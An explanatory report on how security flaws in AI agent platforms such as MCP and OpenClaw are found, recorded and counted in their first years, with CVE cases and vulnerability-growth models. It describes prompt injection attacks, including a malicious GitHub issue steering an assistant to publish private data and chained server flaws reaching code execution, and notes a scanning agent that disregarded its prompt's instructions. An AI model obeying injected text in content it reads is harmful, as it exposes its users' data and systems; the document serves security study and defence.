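# How security vulnerabilities in new AI agent and tool-use platforms change in their first years

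## What an agent platform is and how its flaws are recorded

An AI agent platform is software that lets a language model act on a computer. The model only takes in and produces text, and the platform uses some of that output to run commands, read files, open web pages or send messages. Each function the model can call in this way is a tool. These platforms reached the public in 2023, and people have since connected them to mailboxes, source code, company databases and their own laptops. A security flaw in a platform can therefore expose whatever its agent can reach.

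Much of the public evidence on how such flaws change over time comes from two platforms, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and OpenClaw. MCP is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools. A program that offers tools over MCP is an MCP server, and the part of the AI application that connects to it is the MCP client. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

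### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks her agent over chat to check the open issues on her project. An issue is a note, usually a bug report, that anyone may post on the page of a public code project.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces the path of an incoming message through OpenClaw's source code. First, an adapter for each chat service receives the message, checks the sender against an allowlist (a list of the only senders permitted) and passes the message to a central broker called the gateway. Hostile input at this stage comes from a stranger who passes for a permitted sender.

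Next the application assembles the model's context, which is the text the model will read. OpenClaw puts standing instructions, earlier conversation and the text of any loaded skills ahead of the new message. A skill is a folder of instructions and files that gives the agent an ability. An MCP application also shows the model which tools are available. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) describes the first version, in which the desktop application started each server as a separate process and each server presented its own list of tools. Anyone who writes a skill or tool description therefore writes part of what the model reads before the user has asked for anything. Anyone who can alter the agent's stored memory can do the same. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenClaw keeps this memory in plain text files and loads it at startup.

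The model then emits a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. In a sample from the Model Context Protocol project (2026), the tool is "search" and the query is "otters". The call does nothing by itself, because a language model can only emit text. As OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained, another process has to carry out any instructions the text contains. An attacker rarely writes the call directly, although someone who controls the model provider's replies could, but everyone who contributed to the context can influence it. Suwansathit and colleagues stress that the runtime, the part of the platform that executes calls, cannot distinguish a call that an attacker steered from one that the user wanted.

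The runtime checks the call and runs it. For a shell command, OpenClaw looks for the command on a second allowlist, checks whether the user has approved it, and then runs it either in a sandbox container (an isolated environment with limited reach) or directly on the machine. User approval is a weaker check than it sounds, because most users set the agent to approve every action of a given type automatically, according to a Microsoft assessment cited by Li and colleagues. At this stage, hostile input is in the call's arguments, as a file name, web address or command fragment that an attacker planted earlier. The tool itself may also be hostile, since an MCP server is someone else's program and may not work as described.

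Finally, the application adds the result to the context. In the programmer's case, the result is the text of the open issues, so the context now includes words written by every stranger who posted one. The application calls the model again with the longer context, and the cycle repeats if the model emits another call. OpenClaw's default settings don't limit the number of rounds, so one poisoned result can trigger a long series of actions.

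### The basic kinds of flaw

The programmer's request comes from a real case. In May 2025, researchers at the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious issue on a public project could lead an assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting site, to copy data from the user's private projects and post it publicly. The attack used **prompt injection**, which is text from an outside source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Red Hat, the software company, attributes the case to agents' trust in outside content and to weak permission checks, rather than to an ordinary bug in the server's code.

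A **confused deputy** is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it for someone who doesn't. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an MCP server that connects many clients to one outside service. The server uses a single identity with that service, and a cookie in the user's browser records that she once consented. A malicious client can exploit that earlier consent to obtain an authorization code that gives access to her account, without her being asked again.

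**Remote code execution** means an attacker can run commands on a machine from elsewhere. *A Timeline of Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Breaches* (Maheshwar, 2025) describes a July 2025 example in mcp-remote, a connector that local applications use to reach remote MCP servers. A malicious server could reply with a specially crafted login address, which mcp-remote passed directly to the user's system shell. Users had downloaded the connector more than 437,000 times.

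**Path traversal** lets a request reach files outside the permitted folder. The standard method uses "../" to move up out of the folder. Anthropic's Filesystem server, which gives a model access to chosen folders, had a variant of this flaw. It accepted any path that began with a permitted path, so permission for the folder "allow_dir" also gave access to a neighbouring folder, "allow_dir_sensitive_credentials".

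**Server-side request forgery (SSRF)** makes a server send requests to addresses that an attacker chooses. For example, an outsider cannot open a company's internal administration panel, but a server that runs a web-fetching tool inside the company's network can. The security firm Bishop Fox lists such panels among the usual targets, along with the cloud metadata addresses from which a server may obtain its own credentials. It cites CVE-2026-27826, a flaw in the most widely used MCP server for Atlassian's workplace software. That MCP server has over 4 million downloads.

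These labels overlap, so two analysts can classify the same flaws in good faith and report different shares for each type. Prompt injection and SSRF describe how an attacker gets in, while remote code execution describes what the attacker can do afterward. Bishop Fox traces the Atlassian flaw from entry to remote code execution. The GitHub case is both a prompt injection and a confused deputy, because the assistant could access private projects that the attacker could not.

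### The platforms and their dates

OpenAI cautiously opened ChatGPT to outside tools, which it called plugins, on 23 March 2023. It admitted developers from a waiting list, and twelve companies, including Expedia and Slack, built the first plugins. OpenAI's own web browser plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms, and its code interpreter ran in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI's testers had already found that plugins released without safeguards could perform prompt injection, so the problem was publicly documented twenty months before MCP existed.

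Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024, with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). Any developer could write a server. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that houses open-source projects, announced that MCP would move to its new Agentic AI Foundation and said that more than 10,000 servers had been published.

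OpenClaw began two weeks before that transfer as Clawdbot, a weekend project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. Li and colleagues date its release to 24 November 2025. After trademark objections from Anthropic, it became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on 29 January, so anyone who wants the full history of its flaws has to search under all three names. When announcing the last name, the project claimed 2 million visitors in one week and listed 34 security-related changes to the code.

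The latest revision of MCP appeared on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes it as the fifth release of the specification. The revision simplified how clients and servers exchange requests and tightened the rules on authorization. By then developers were downloading the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month. In early October 2026, MCP was almost two years old and OpenClaw was almost one.

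### How a flaw becomes public

A researcher who finds a flaw and wants it fixed will usually report it privately to the maintainers, so they can write a patch before others learn how to exploit it. The maintainers release the patch and publish an advisory, a notice of one flaw in one product that names the affected versions and the fixed version. Someone may also request a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that people discussing the flaw know they mean the same one. A severity score often follows. Evidence that attackers have exploited the flaw comes last, if anyone finds any. The United States cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of CVEs that it has evidence attackers have exploited.

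This orderly process needs people to run it. OpenClaw had no security response team in the first weeks after it became famous, according to Li and colleagues. A second wave of 150 advisories arrived in the last twelve days of February 2026, while the maintainers were still merging patches for the first wave.

An advisory records when maintainers acknowledged a flaw, but it gives little information about how long the flaw had existed and none about how many people have installed the fix. For several releases, one of OpenClaw's sender checks accepted display names, which any user can change, and the project's own tests confirmed that the feature worked. Li and colleagues cite live checks from late March 2026 that found more than 15,000 OpenClaw installations open to takeover by already known routes.

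There are fewer CVEs than advisories, and vulnerability counts can vary widely depending on which records are used. Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Li and colleagues, who relied on public trackers, report more than 100 advisories and more than 10 published CVEs for the same software over roughly the same period. Comparisons between platforms or months are meaningful only if they use the same counting rule.

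The usual severity score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and combines how easy an attack is with how much harm it does. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. CVE-2026-25253, which let a malicious web page take over a user's OpenClaw agent, has a score of 8.8. The base score doesn't reflect how many people run the software, whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, or what an attacker could do by combining it with others. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the flaws in three OpenClaw advisories, none rated above High, could together let an attacker without a login run commands on the host machine.

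Some flaws leave hardly any record. When a flaw is in a hosted service, the operator fixes it on its own machines and customers have nothing to install, so the public learns of it only if the operator or the finder publishes it. Maheshwar lists two cases from 2025 that were made public. A bug in the MCP feature of Asana, a project-management service, could have let one customer see another's data. At Smithery, which hosts MCP servers for others, a path traversal flaw exposed a credential that controlled more than 3,000 applications. He gives no CVE for either, and there is no way to know how many similar fixes were never disclosed. Red Hat adds that many companies run private MCP servers in obscure settings, and flaws in these may never reach a public list.

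Design weaknesses are even harder to record, because an advisory has to identify a faulty version and a repaired one. Li and colleagues treat OpenClaw's exposure to prompt injection as a property of its architecture, since the model reads trusted instructions and untrusted content together, and their table of OpenClaw flaws gives it no severity score. OpenClaw's own announcement called prompt injection an unsolved problem across the industry. A particular injection route can still get an advisory if a maintainer can close it, as happened with chat channel descriptions that OpenClaw copied into the model's instructions. But only 11 of the 470 advisories, 2.3 per cent, concern the model's context. That share is low at least partly because design weaknesses are hard to record in advisories, so it does not show that injection is a small part of the danger.

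Evidence of exploitation needs the most care, because writers on security often use "breach" for a successful demonstration. Of the nine incidents in Maheshwar's timeline of breaches, only one clearly describes an attacker attacking real victims. In that case, discovered in September 2025, a fake server for the email service Postmark sent its author a copy of every message. The others are bugs or demonstrations, most of them the work of researchers. The Postmark package did what its author intended, so the case involved no flaw in anyone's code and does not belong in a catalogue of software flaws.

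Describing how a platform's security changes with age requires answering four questions from these records. How many flaws does the platform have, and does a rising count reflect worse software or more people looking for flaws? What kinds of flaws are they, given that some kinds rarely receive an advisory? How soon do maintainers fix a flaw, and how soon do users install the fix? How soon do attackers exploit it? The last two questions require dates that are often missing from the public record. An advisory gives its publication date but seldom the date the flaw was privately reported, and the date of a first attack is known only if somebody detected the attack and published their findings.

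## How the number of reported flaws rises after launch

The number of flaws people report in a program each day is roughly proportional to how many undiscovered flaws it has, how much time people spend searching, and how easy the flaws are to find. Suppose a program has 200 undiscovered flaws, researchers spend 50 hours a day searching it, and each hour has a one in 2,000 chance of exposing any particular flaw. They will find about five flaws a day. If the program becomes famous and researchers spend 500 hours a day on it, they will find about 50 a day in the same code.

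Users would most like to know the number of undiscovered flaws, which nobody can observe. Researchers have tried to infer it from how reports build up over time.

### What older software showed

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei, Blaze and Smith measured how long new releases of popular operating systems, servers and desktop programs went before anyone disclosed a first vulnerability. In roughly six out of ten releases, this took longer than the wait between the first vulnerability and the second, whereas engineers expect ordinary bugs to surface fastest just after release. They called this longer initial wait the honeymoon, and concluded that its length depended mainly on how familiar people were with the software, and much less on how well its developers had written it. Code carried over from earlier versions was a large source of the flaws that followed.

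OpenClaw also went 68 days from its release without an advisory in the set that Suwansathit and colleagues collected. The first is dated 31 January 2026, and by 16 February there were 73. According to Li and colleagues, OpenClaw drew only modest attention in its first two months. The first advisory came two days after the project took its final name and went viral.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied whether software becomes more secure as it ages by following OpenBSD, an operating system known for its focus on security, through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. By the end, 61 per cent of the code predated the first version studied and had not changed since, and 62 per cent of the reported vulnerabilities had been present in that first version. People reported these old vulnerabilities less often over time, so the old code did improve, but slowly, with a median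 lifetime of at least 2.6 years for an old vulnerability. Ozment and Schechter had no direct measure of search effort, so some of the decline could reflect waning interest.

Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya combined growing interest and a shrinking supply of flaws in a model they published in 2005:

dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

Here Ω is the number of flaws reported by time t, and dΩ/dt is the rate of new reports. B is the total that will eventually be reported, and A is a constant, estimated from the data, that scales the rate. The factor B − Ω, the number of flaws still to be found, shrinks as reports come in. The factor Ω stands in for interest and experience, on the assumption that software with many known flaws is usually popular and well understood.

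Solving the equation gives an S-shaped curve:

Ω(t) = B / (1 + BCe^(−ABt))

The constant C depends on the starting count, and e is the base of natural logarithms. Reports are rare at first, then come quickly, then tail off. The product Ω(B − Ω) is largest when its two factors are equal, so the rate peaks when Ω is half of B, the final total. Doubling the count at the peak therefore gives an estimate of the final total. Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted the curve to releases of Windows and Red Hat Linux, and it fit several of them well.

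### The OpenClaw series

Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw's first 470 advisories into three waves. Dividing each wave by its length gives the daily rates.

| Period in 2026 | New advisories | Days | Per day | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 17 | 4.3 | 73 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12 | 12.5 | 223 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 46 | 5.4 | 470 |

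By mid-April the number of reported flaws had reached 470, too many to fit the pattern that Alhazmi and Malaiya described, although the earlier counts resembled it, with a slow start followed by a rush and a decline. The rush took the total from 73 to 223. If the rate peaked halfway through the rush, the count at the peak was about 148, and the pattern implies a final total of about twice that, just under 300.

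Fitting the curve to all three running totals is a fairer test than putting the peak in the middle of a wave. With A, B and C free to vary, the curve can pass exactly through 73, 223 and 470, and it then levels off at about 471. OpenClaw should therefore have had almost nothing left to report after 15 April, but it counted 535 published advisories by 30 April. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, fetched 602 advisories covering the period to 15 May.

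These totals are probably comparable. Zhang and colleagues asked GitHub for every advisory the project had published. Suwansathit and colleagues describe their 470 only as "filed", but OpenClaw's founder gave nearly the same figure, roughly 469 published, in a talk summarised on the page for AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*. He had received 1,142 reports by then, so a count of everything filed would have been far higher. If both totals count published advisories, OpenClaw published about 4.4 new ones a day between mid-April and mid-May, only slightly fewer than before. The 446 advisories that Zhang and colleagues analysed are not a comparable total, because they exclude 130 whose fix could not be recovered and 26 more whose affected files had no code the researchers' tools could scan.

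A count taken during the third wave also fits the model badly. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, found 255 advisories on the project's page on 10 March. That implies about three new advisories a day in early March and about six a day over the next five weeks. The model's rate has a single peak, but OpenClaw's rate fell and then rose again.

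*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest total, 629 OpenClaw advisories on 23 September. It counts only advisories that GitHub had reviewed and entered in its central database. The earlier total of 602 comes from the project's own page, which can include advisories that have not reached that database. The difference of 27 over four months therefore can't show whether the rate slowed over the summer.

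### Why the curve fails

In the model, interest grows with the number of known flaws, but OpenClaw's fame grew for other reasons. Li and colleagues track it by GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. OpenClaw gained about 15,000 stars a day in the four days after its final renaming, 6,600 a day in February and fewer than 1,000 a day after 24 March. Advisories peaked two to four weeks after star growth did, a plausible delay if researchers first hear of a program, then install it and read its code. Advisories also kept coming after star growth had slowed, and OpenClaw's own account of the reports gives one reason: "Every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy."

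The model also assumes that the final total, B, is fixed. That was reasonable for a release of Windows, whose code mostly stayed the same after Microsoft shipped it, but OpenClaw's code keeps changing. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports more than 80,000 recorded changes to the code by 26 August. Version 2.0 followed a few days later. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that it was the project's largest update, with a rebuilt browser application and cloud sessions that several users can share. Every such addition can bring new flaws, so B keeps changing. The encouraging part of the OpenBSD result concerned code that nobody had changed for years, and OpenClaw has no code that old.

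Advisories also arrive in batches, because auditors search a program intensively for a while and maintainers often publish the results together. A sharp rise in one month may therefore mean only that an audit ended that month. Suwansathit and colleagues call the first 73 advisories a coordinated audit, but several parties were looking for flaws. The security company AISLE claimed in February to have become the leading source of OpenClaw disclosures, according to Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* reports that another company, Endor Labs, had found seven OpenClaw flaws by mid-February. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits completed a review in September that confirmed 24 more.

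Finally, published flaws make later ones easier to find. Zhang and colleagues used 229 OpenClaw advisories from before April to write rules that search for similar patterns with two standard code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. They then tested the rules on 217 later advisories. The added rules raised the share of advisories for which Semgrep flagged a file involved in the fix from 21.7 to 66.8 per cent. For CodeQL, the share rose from 13.8 to 75.1 per cent. But finding the right file is easier than finding the flaw. When the researchers ran the rules on OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 of the alerts, only six were real problems.

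### AI systems as searchers

AI systems can now search code for flaws, which increases the search effort without requiring many more people. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that dozens of the firm's engineers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and other models, found hundreds of bugs across 19 widely used open-source projects in the programme's first week. It quotes a maintainer whose project had already been through a professional audit and "countless" AI audits by outsiders, yet the programme found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. The firm chose this testimonial for its own page, so it may not be typical. If it is accurate, the final total in the Alhazmi–Malaiya model depends on the searchers as well as the code. Reports can level off because one generation of tools has found all it can, then rise again when a better AI model appears.

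Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by 22 May 2026, according to a dashboard quoted in a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) put the number reported to maintainers at 5,087, drawn from 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those. Anthropic counts duplicates and findings that maintainers decline to fix as confirmed, which raises the rate. It also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, with a warning that they may contain false positives.

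In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser describe how the security company Trend Micro used AI to search more than 19,000 public repositories of MCP server code for vulnerabilities. An agent based on Google's Gemini flagged 17,558. Spot checks showed that it was reporting almost every potential issue as a vulnerability, despite instructions in its prompt not to. The researchers changed the prompt and used the same model to criticise the findings, which left just over 15,000. A second agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed a random sample of 2,287 of these and kept 438. The researchers then checked those 438 by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable.

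In most of the rejected findings, the agent had ignored context. For example, it would report that an attacker could insert a write command into a database query on a server that already let its users write to the database. The researchers had also told the agent not to report servers without login checks, because most MCP servers have none. It did not follow that instruction in 17 per cent of cases.

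Oliveira and Fiser estimate that between 600 and 1,650 of the repositories contain exploitable vulnerabilities, with a central figure near 770. The 93 confirmed flaws are 4.1 per cent of the sampled findings, but the researchers applied that percentage to the 19,000 repositories instead of the roughly 15,000 findings from which they drew the sample. Applying it to the findings gives about 610 exploitable flaws, and even fewer affected repositories if some contain several flaws. The estimate could also be too low, because nobody checked the 1,849 findings that the second agent discarded or looked for flaws that the first agent had missed. The sweep supports a rough figure of several hundred exploitable flaws among those the first agent flagged, but it can't establish what share of MCP servers is vulnerable.

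Reports have risen across software generally, so the rising counts for agent platforms are harder to attribute to the platforms themselves. Segal and colleagues found 10,492 GitHub-reviewed advisories published in 2026 by 23 September, against 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the three previous years. OpenClaw contributed more than any other project, but its 629 advisories were only 6 per cent of the total. AI-assisted searching is a likely cause of the rise, but Segal and colleagues looked for traces of AI tools in the fixes, which don't show how people found the flaws. The count also depends on how many vulnerabilities GitHub's staff review. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* explains that the company published fewer reviewed advisories in 2025 than in any year since 2021 because its staff had reviewed far fewer old vulnerabilities.

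### Why trackers disagree, and why a count is not a measure of danger

In the second week of February, during the first wave of OpenClaw advisories, Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reported three published advisories. Later figures differ widely. Radical Notion, a site that compiles vulnerability records, lists 401 CVEs for the main OpenClaw package and 680 for OpenClaw as a vendor, which includes related products such as a Windows component and the skill registry ClawHub. The security company Corgea shows a total of exactly 100, which may be a display limit, and some of its entries are marked as duplicates of other advisories.

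Much of the disagreement comes from the way CVEs are assigned. Gooding reports that in March the security firm VulnCheck offered to handle CVEs for 170 OpenClaw advisories that had none. One OpenClaw maintainer replied that the advisories were "fine at this stage", and MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE programme, objected to such a bulk request. The project's page listed 255 advisories at the time, so anyone who counted only CVEs would have missed most of them. A CVE count can therefore jump when someone assigns CVEs to existing advisories, even if nobody has found a new flaw.

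The number of advisories for PraisonAI, another framework for building agents, depends heavily on whether they are counted by package or by project. Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* analysed 1,352 advisories published for Python packages in the first half of 2026. PraisonAI's main package had 76, two fewer than open-webui, an interface for running language models. But the project publishes under three package names, which together had 120 advisories, more than any other project, even when advisories naming more than one of the packages are counted only once. Thirty-eight of the 120 appeared on 18 June. Costa thinks this points to a systematic audit, and says it's impossible to tell from the records whether AI took part.

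Costa recounted the AI-related advisories without PraisonAI to check whether one large audit explained the overall rise. The monthly number for the remaining AI packages still grew from 16 in January to 47 in June. Her employer, Safety, sells a vulnerability database and has an interest in the trend. Reports were also rising for software of every kind that year, although the share of the Python advisories that concerned AI tools roughly doubled, from 16 to 34 per cent.

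The blog flyingpenguin divides 433 OpenClaw CVEs by the days since release, gets 2.64 "security failures per day" and asks whether any software has ever been this bad. That rate measures how fast people found and recorded flaws, so it would be zero for a program that nobody had examined. OpenClaw's rejections of reports are not independent evidence of safety either, because the project decides what counts as invalid, using its own definition of expected behaviour. By 30 April it had closed 746 of 1,309 reports as invalid. The share was higher among reports marked critical, at 95 of 109, according to *OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. Many of these may well have been worthless, such as complaints that an agent ran commands when it was built to do so.

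Interpreting the count also requires knowing how severe the flaws are. Among Costa's Python packages, the PDF library pypdf had 26 advisories, none of them rated high or critical, whereas 83 per cent of PraisonAI's were. All 120 PraisonAI advisories name a fixed version, so even the severity ratings do not establish how much danger its users face today. Users who have updated are safe from those flaws if the fixes work, but they remain exposed to any that nobody has found. Their risk depends more on how quickly they update, and whether attackers act first, than on the total number of advisories.

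When people keep searching a platform hard for flaws, a fall in severity is a better sign of improvement than a fall in the count. OpenClaw shows an early hint of falling severity. Of the 446 advisories that Zhang and colleagues analysed, 146 were high or critical, about a third. The Trail of Bits review in September confirmed two high-severity flaws out of 24 and no critical ones. The second sample is small and different people assigned the ratings, so the difference could disappear in the next audit.

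## Ordinary software flaws in new agent tools

Most reported flaws in MCP software are of kinds that programmers already knew from older programs. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 53 disclosed flaws in 45 open-source MCP servers. Twenty-seven were command injection, in which a value that should be plain data becomes part of a command the machine runs. Nine were path traversal, six gave unauthorized people access, and three were SSRF.

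### Why agent tools have old flaws

An MCP tool is often a thin layer over a command-line program, a folder, a database or a web service. Its code takes values from the model and passes them on. If the code doesn't check those values first, a file name can lead to path traversal, a web address to SSRF, and a fragment of a command to command injection.

Shi and colleagues sorted 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers by purpose. Only 5 per cent were for running terminal commands, yet command injection made up half of the disclosed flaws. Many tools with other purposes probably start a command-line program to do their job. Researchers may also look for command injection first, because it gives an attacker so much control.

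Developers may have left out input checks because they expected a cooperative caller. A program on a user's own machine can usually trust the user's input, since the user could type the same command directly. On an agent platform, the input comes from a model that may have been influenced by strangers' text. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) found that inadequate input checking contributed to 18 of the 24 MCP flaws it studied. Tool descriptions seldom warn the model either; only 7 per cent of those that Shi and colleagues examined mentioned any security limit.

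Many servers have no login for a similar reason. In MCP's local mode, the server runs on the user's machine, where outsiders cannot connect to it, so a login seems unnecessary. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, argues that developers then put servers on the internet without replacing the protection that local mode had supplied. The protocol made OAuth, a standard system for logins and permissions, optional, and cheap hosting services give any program a public address. In May 2026, Padilla searched Censys, a catalogue of machines on the internet, and got about 21,000 results for MCP. Two popular data stores, Elasticsearch and Redis, had earlier shipped without logins and needed large-scale repair.

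An attacker can sometimes use the owner's browser to reach a server that runs only on the owner's machine. He et al. describe a flaw in MCP's TypeScript software kit, CVE-2025-66414, that allowed this through an attack called DNS rebinding. The victim opens a page on the attacker's site, and the attacker then points the site's domain name to the victim's own machine. The browser still treats it as the same site, so the page can send requests to the local MCP server. Version 1.24.0 of the kit turned on protection against this, but every project built with the kit had to update before its users were safe.

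### Four cases

MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, had a flaw that allowed remote code execution. Its interface sends requests to a proxy, a go-between program on the developer's machine. To test a local server, the proxy has to start it by running a command. According to the security company Wiz, the proxy did not authenticate requests, so anyone who could get a request to it could make it run commands. Two parties reported the flaw separately, in March and April 2025, and version 0.14.1 fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.4, and NIST, which runs the United States vulnerability database, classes it as missing authentication.

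The mcp-remote flaw described earlier, in which a malicious server's login address could run as a command, is CVE-2025-6514. According to the security company JFrog, mcp-remote asks the server for that address during login and tries to open it in the user's browser. The untrusted party was the server, which the user had chosen to connect to. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected and scores the flaw at 9.6.

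Anthropic's own Git server, which lets a model work with code repositories, had three flaws. An operator could confine the server to one repository, but the server didn't properly check the path in each call, so a call could name a different repository (CVE-2025-68145). The tool that creates repositories had no such restriction (CVE-2025-68143). Two other tools passed values straight to Git (CVE-2025-68144). Git reads a value that begins with a dash as an option, so an attacker could change what a harmless-looking command did, for example by making it write its output to a file. He et al. classify this last flaw as command injection. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* uses the narrower term argument injection, which fits an attack that alters a permitted command instead of adding a new one.

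The security company Cyata found all three flaws, and used the Git server together with Anthropic's Filesystem server to run code of its choice. The Filesystem server could write files and the Git server could run Git on them. An attacker could trigger this through prompt injection, without access to the victim's machine. Auditing each server separately could miss dangers that come from combining them, and a user with ten servers has 45 pairs to check. Cyata reported the flaws in June 2025 and Anthropic fixed them that December. TechRadar advises users to run version 2025.12.18, one release later than the one He and colleagues give as the fix.

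In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin says he reported the SSRF flaw to five unrelated organisations: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Each organisation's server took an address, or part of one, from the agent and sent a request there without checking where it led.

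Google's flaw, CVE-2026-14540, was in MCP Toolbox for Databases. A crafted value in a request could make the server contact an internal address, and the server didn't adequately limit redirects from one address to another. Google's fix checks the IP address against lists of permitted and forbidden ranges and guards against DNS rebinding. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documents. One checked the domain against an allowlist, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan introduced the flaw in its version of a component copied from an Amazon project, which never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

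Simple address checks often fail to prevent server-side request forgery (SSRF). Shi and colleagues describe an SSRF flaw in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text. The first fix blocked private addresses, but a user pointed out that the check came from another project and had the same loopholes.

Mohiuddin had argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code would all produce it. The five cases support him, but they don't show how common the mistake is, because a researcher who looks for one mistake will find examples of it. Google's case has a public advisory, while the details of the other four come from Mohiuddin's own account.

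### How common the flaws are

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, tried to measure how common such flaws are across MCP's public registry. The registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Kraishan could fetch source code for 14,353. A scanner checked up to 40 files from each project against 31 text patterns covering eight classes of weakness. It flagged 11.14 per cent of the servers for at least one high-severity problem.

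Most of these had what Kraishan calls unauthenticated network exposure, meaning code that accepts connections from any network, switches off login checks or lets any website send requests. The scanner flagged 9.57 per cent of servers for this, 1.33 per cent for SSRF and 1.06 per cent for command injection. High-severity findings were most common among the 308 servers that used a deprecated method of connecting over a network. Of these, 44 per cent had such findings, compared with 12 per cent of servers using the current method.

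Kraishan then checked by hand how often the scanner was right, using 42 findings from each of seven classes. (The eighth class had no findings to check.) For network exposure, 30 of the 42 were real. For command injection, only 7 were, or 17 per cent. Multiplying each class's share of servers by its accuracy gives a corrected share:

Network exposure: 9.57% × 30/42 ≈ 6.8%

Command injection: 1.06% × 7/42 ≈ 0.18%

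After the same correction for every high-severity class, about 7.6 per cent of servers remain.

Accuracy differs so much because only some flaws are visible in a single line. A setting that accepts connections from every network can usually be identified from its line alone. For command injection, a text pattern can find a line that runs a command containing a variable, but whether that line is dangerous depends on where the variable came from, how the program processed it, and whether it reaches a shell. The line may be harmless if the variable is a folder name from the program's own settings, but it may be a serious flaw if the folder name comes from the model. To tell these cases apart, someone has to follow the value through the rest of the program. Trend Micro's AI-assisted search of MCP code also produced many false alarms because the agent ignored context.

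The 17 per cent figure is based on only 42 checked findings, so the plausible range is 8 to 31 per cent. One person did all the labelling and counted every undecidable case as a false alarm, which lowers the figure.

Kraishan also read 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found real problems in two. The scan covered about 249,000 files, so the same rate across all of them would mean roughly 4,000 missed problems, nearly as many as the scanner's 4,719 findings. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the share of servers with a serious flaw could be well above 7.6 per cent.

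Kraishan cites an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues, which ran automated code analysis on 1,899 open-source servers and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2 per cent. That is close to Kraishan's corrected figure, but the similarity doesn't confirm either figure, because the studies looked for different things and their tools may make different errors.

*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger figure, with code analysers flagging weaknesses in 86.0 per cent of 222 Python servers that each had more than 100 stars. The gap is partly due to how the study defines a weakness. Kumar and colleagues counted weaknesses of any severity and treated every client as untrusted, so a missing login counts as a weakness even on a server that only its owner can reach. Missing authorization and missing authentication made up 46 per cent of their 15,962 findings. The servers'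 popularity doesn't explain the gap, since Kraishan's scanner flagged the most popular tenth of servers less often than the rest.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted many of the search rules for that study. The team revised them until they ran without errors, but a working rule can still flag harmless code. Kraishan's accuracy rates can't be used to correct the 86 per cent figure, because the tools were different and the affected servers averaged 84 findings each. If the errors were scattered at random, most of those servers would have at least one real weakness even at a low accuracy rate, but if one bad rule repeatedly flagged harmless code, many might have no real weakness. Finding out would require checking a sample of the servers by hand.

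Padilla tested live MCP servers instead of reading code. Four scans in July 2026 found 640 different servers on the internet, and Padilla sent requests to the tools on 414 of them. The tests flagged 38 servers for command injection and 29 for SSRF. Padilla manually confirmed 68 flaws of all kinds but did not measure how often the automated tests were wrong.

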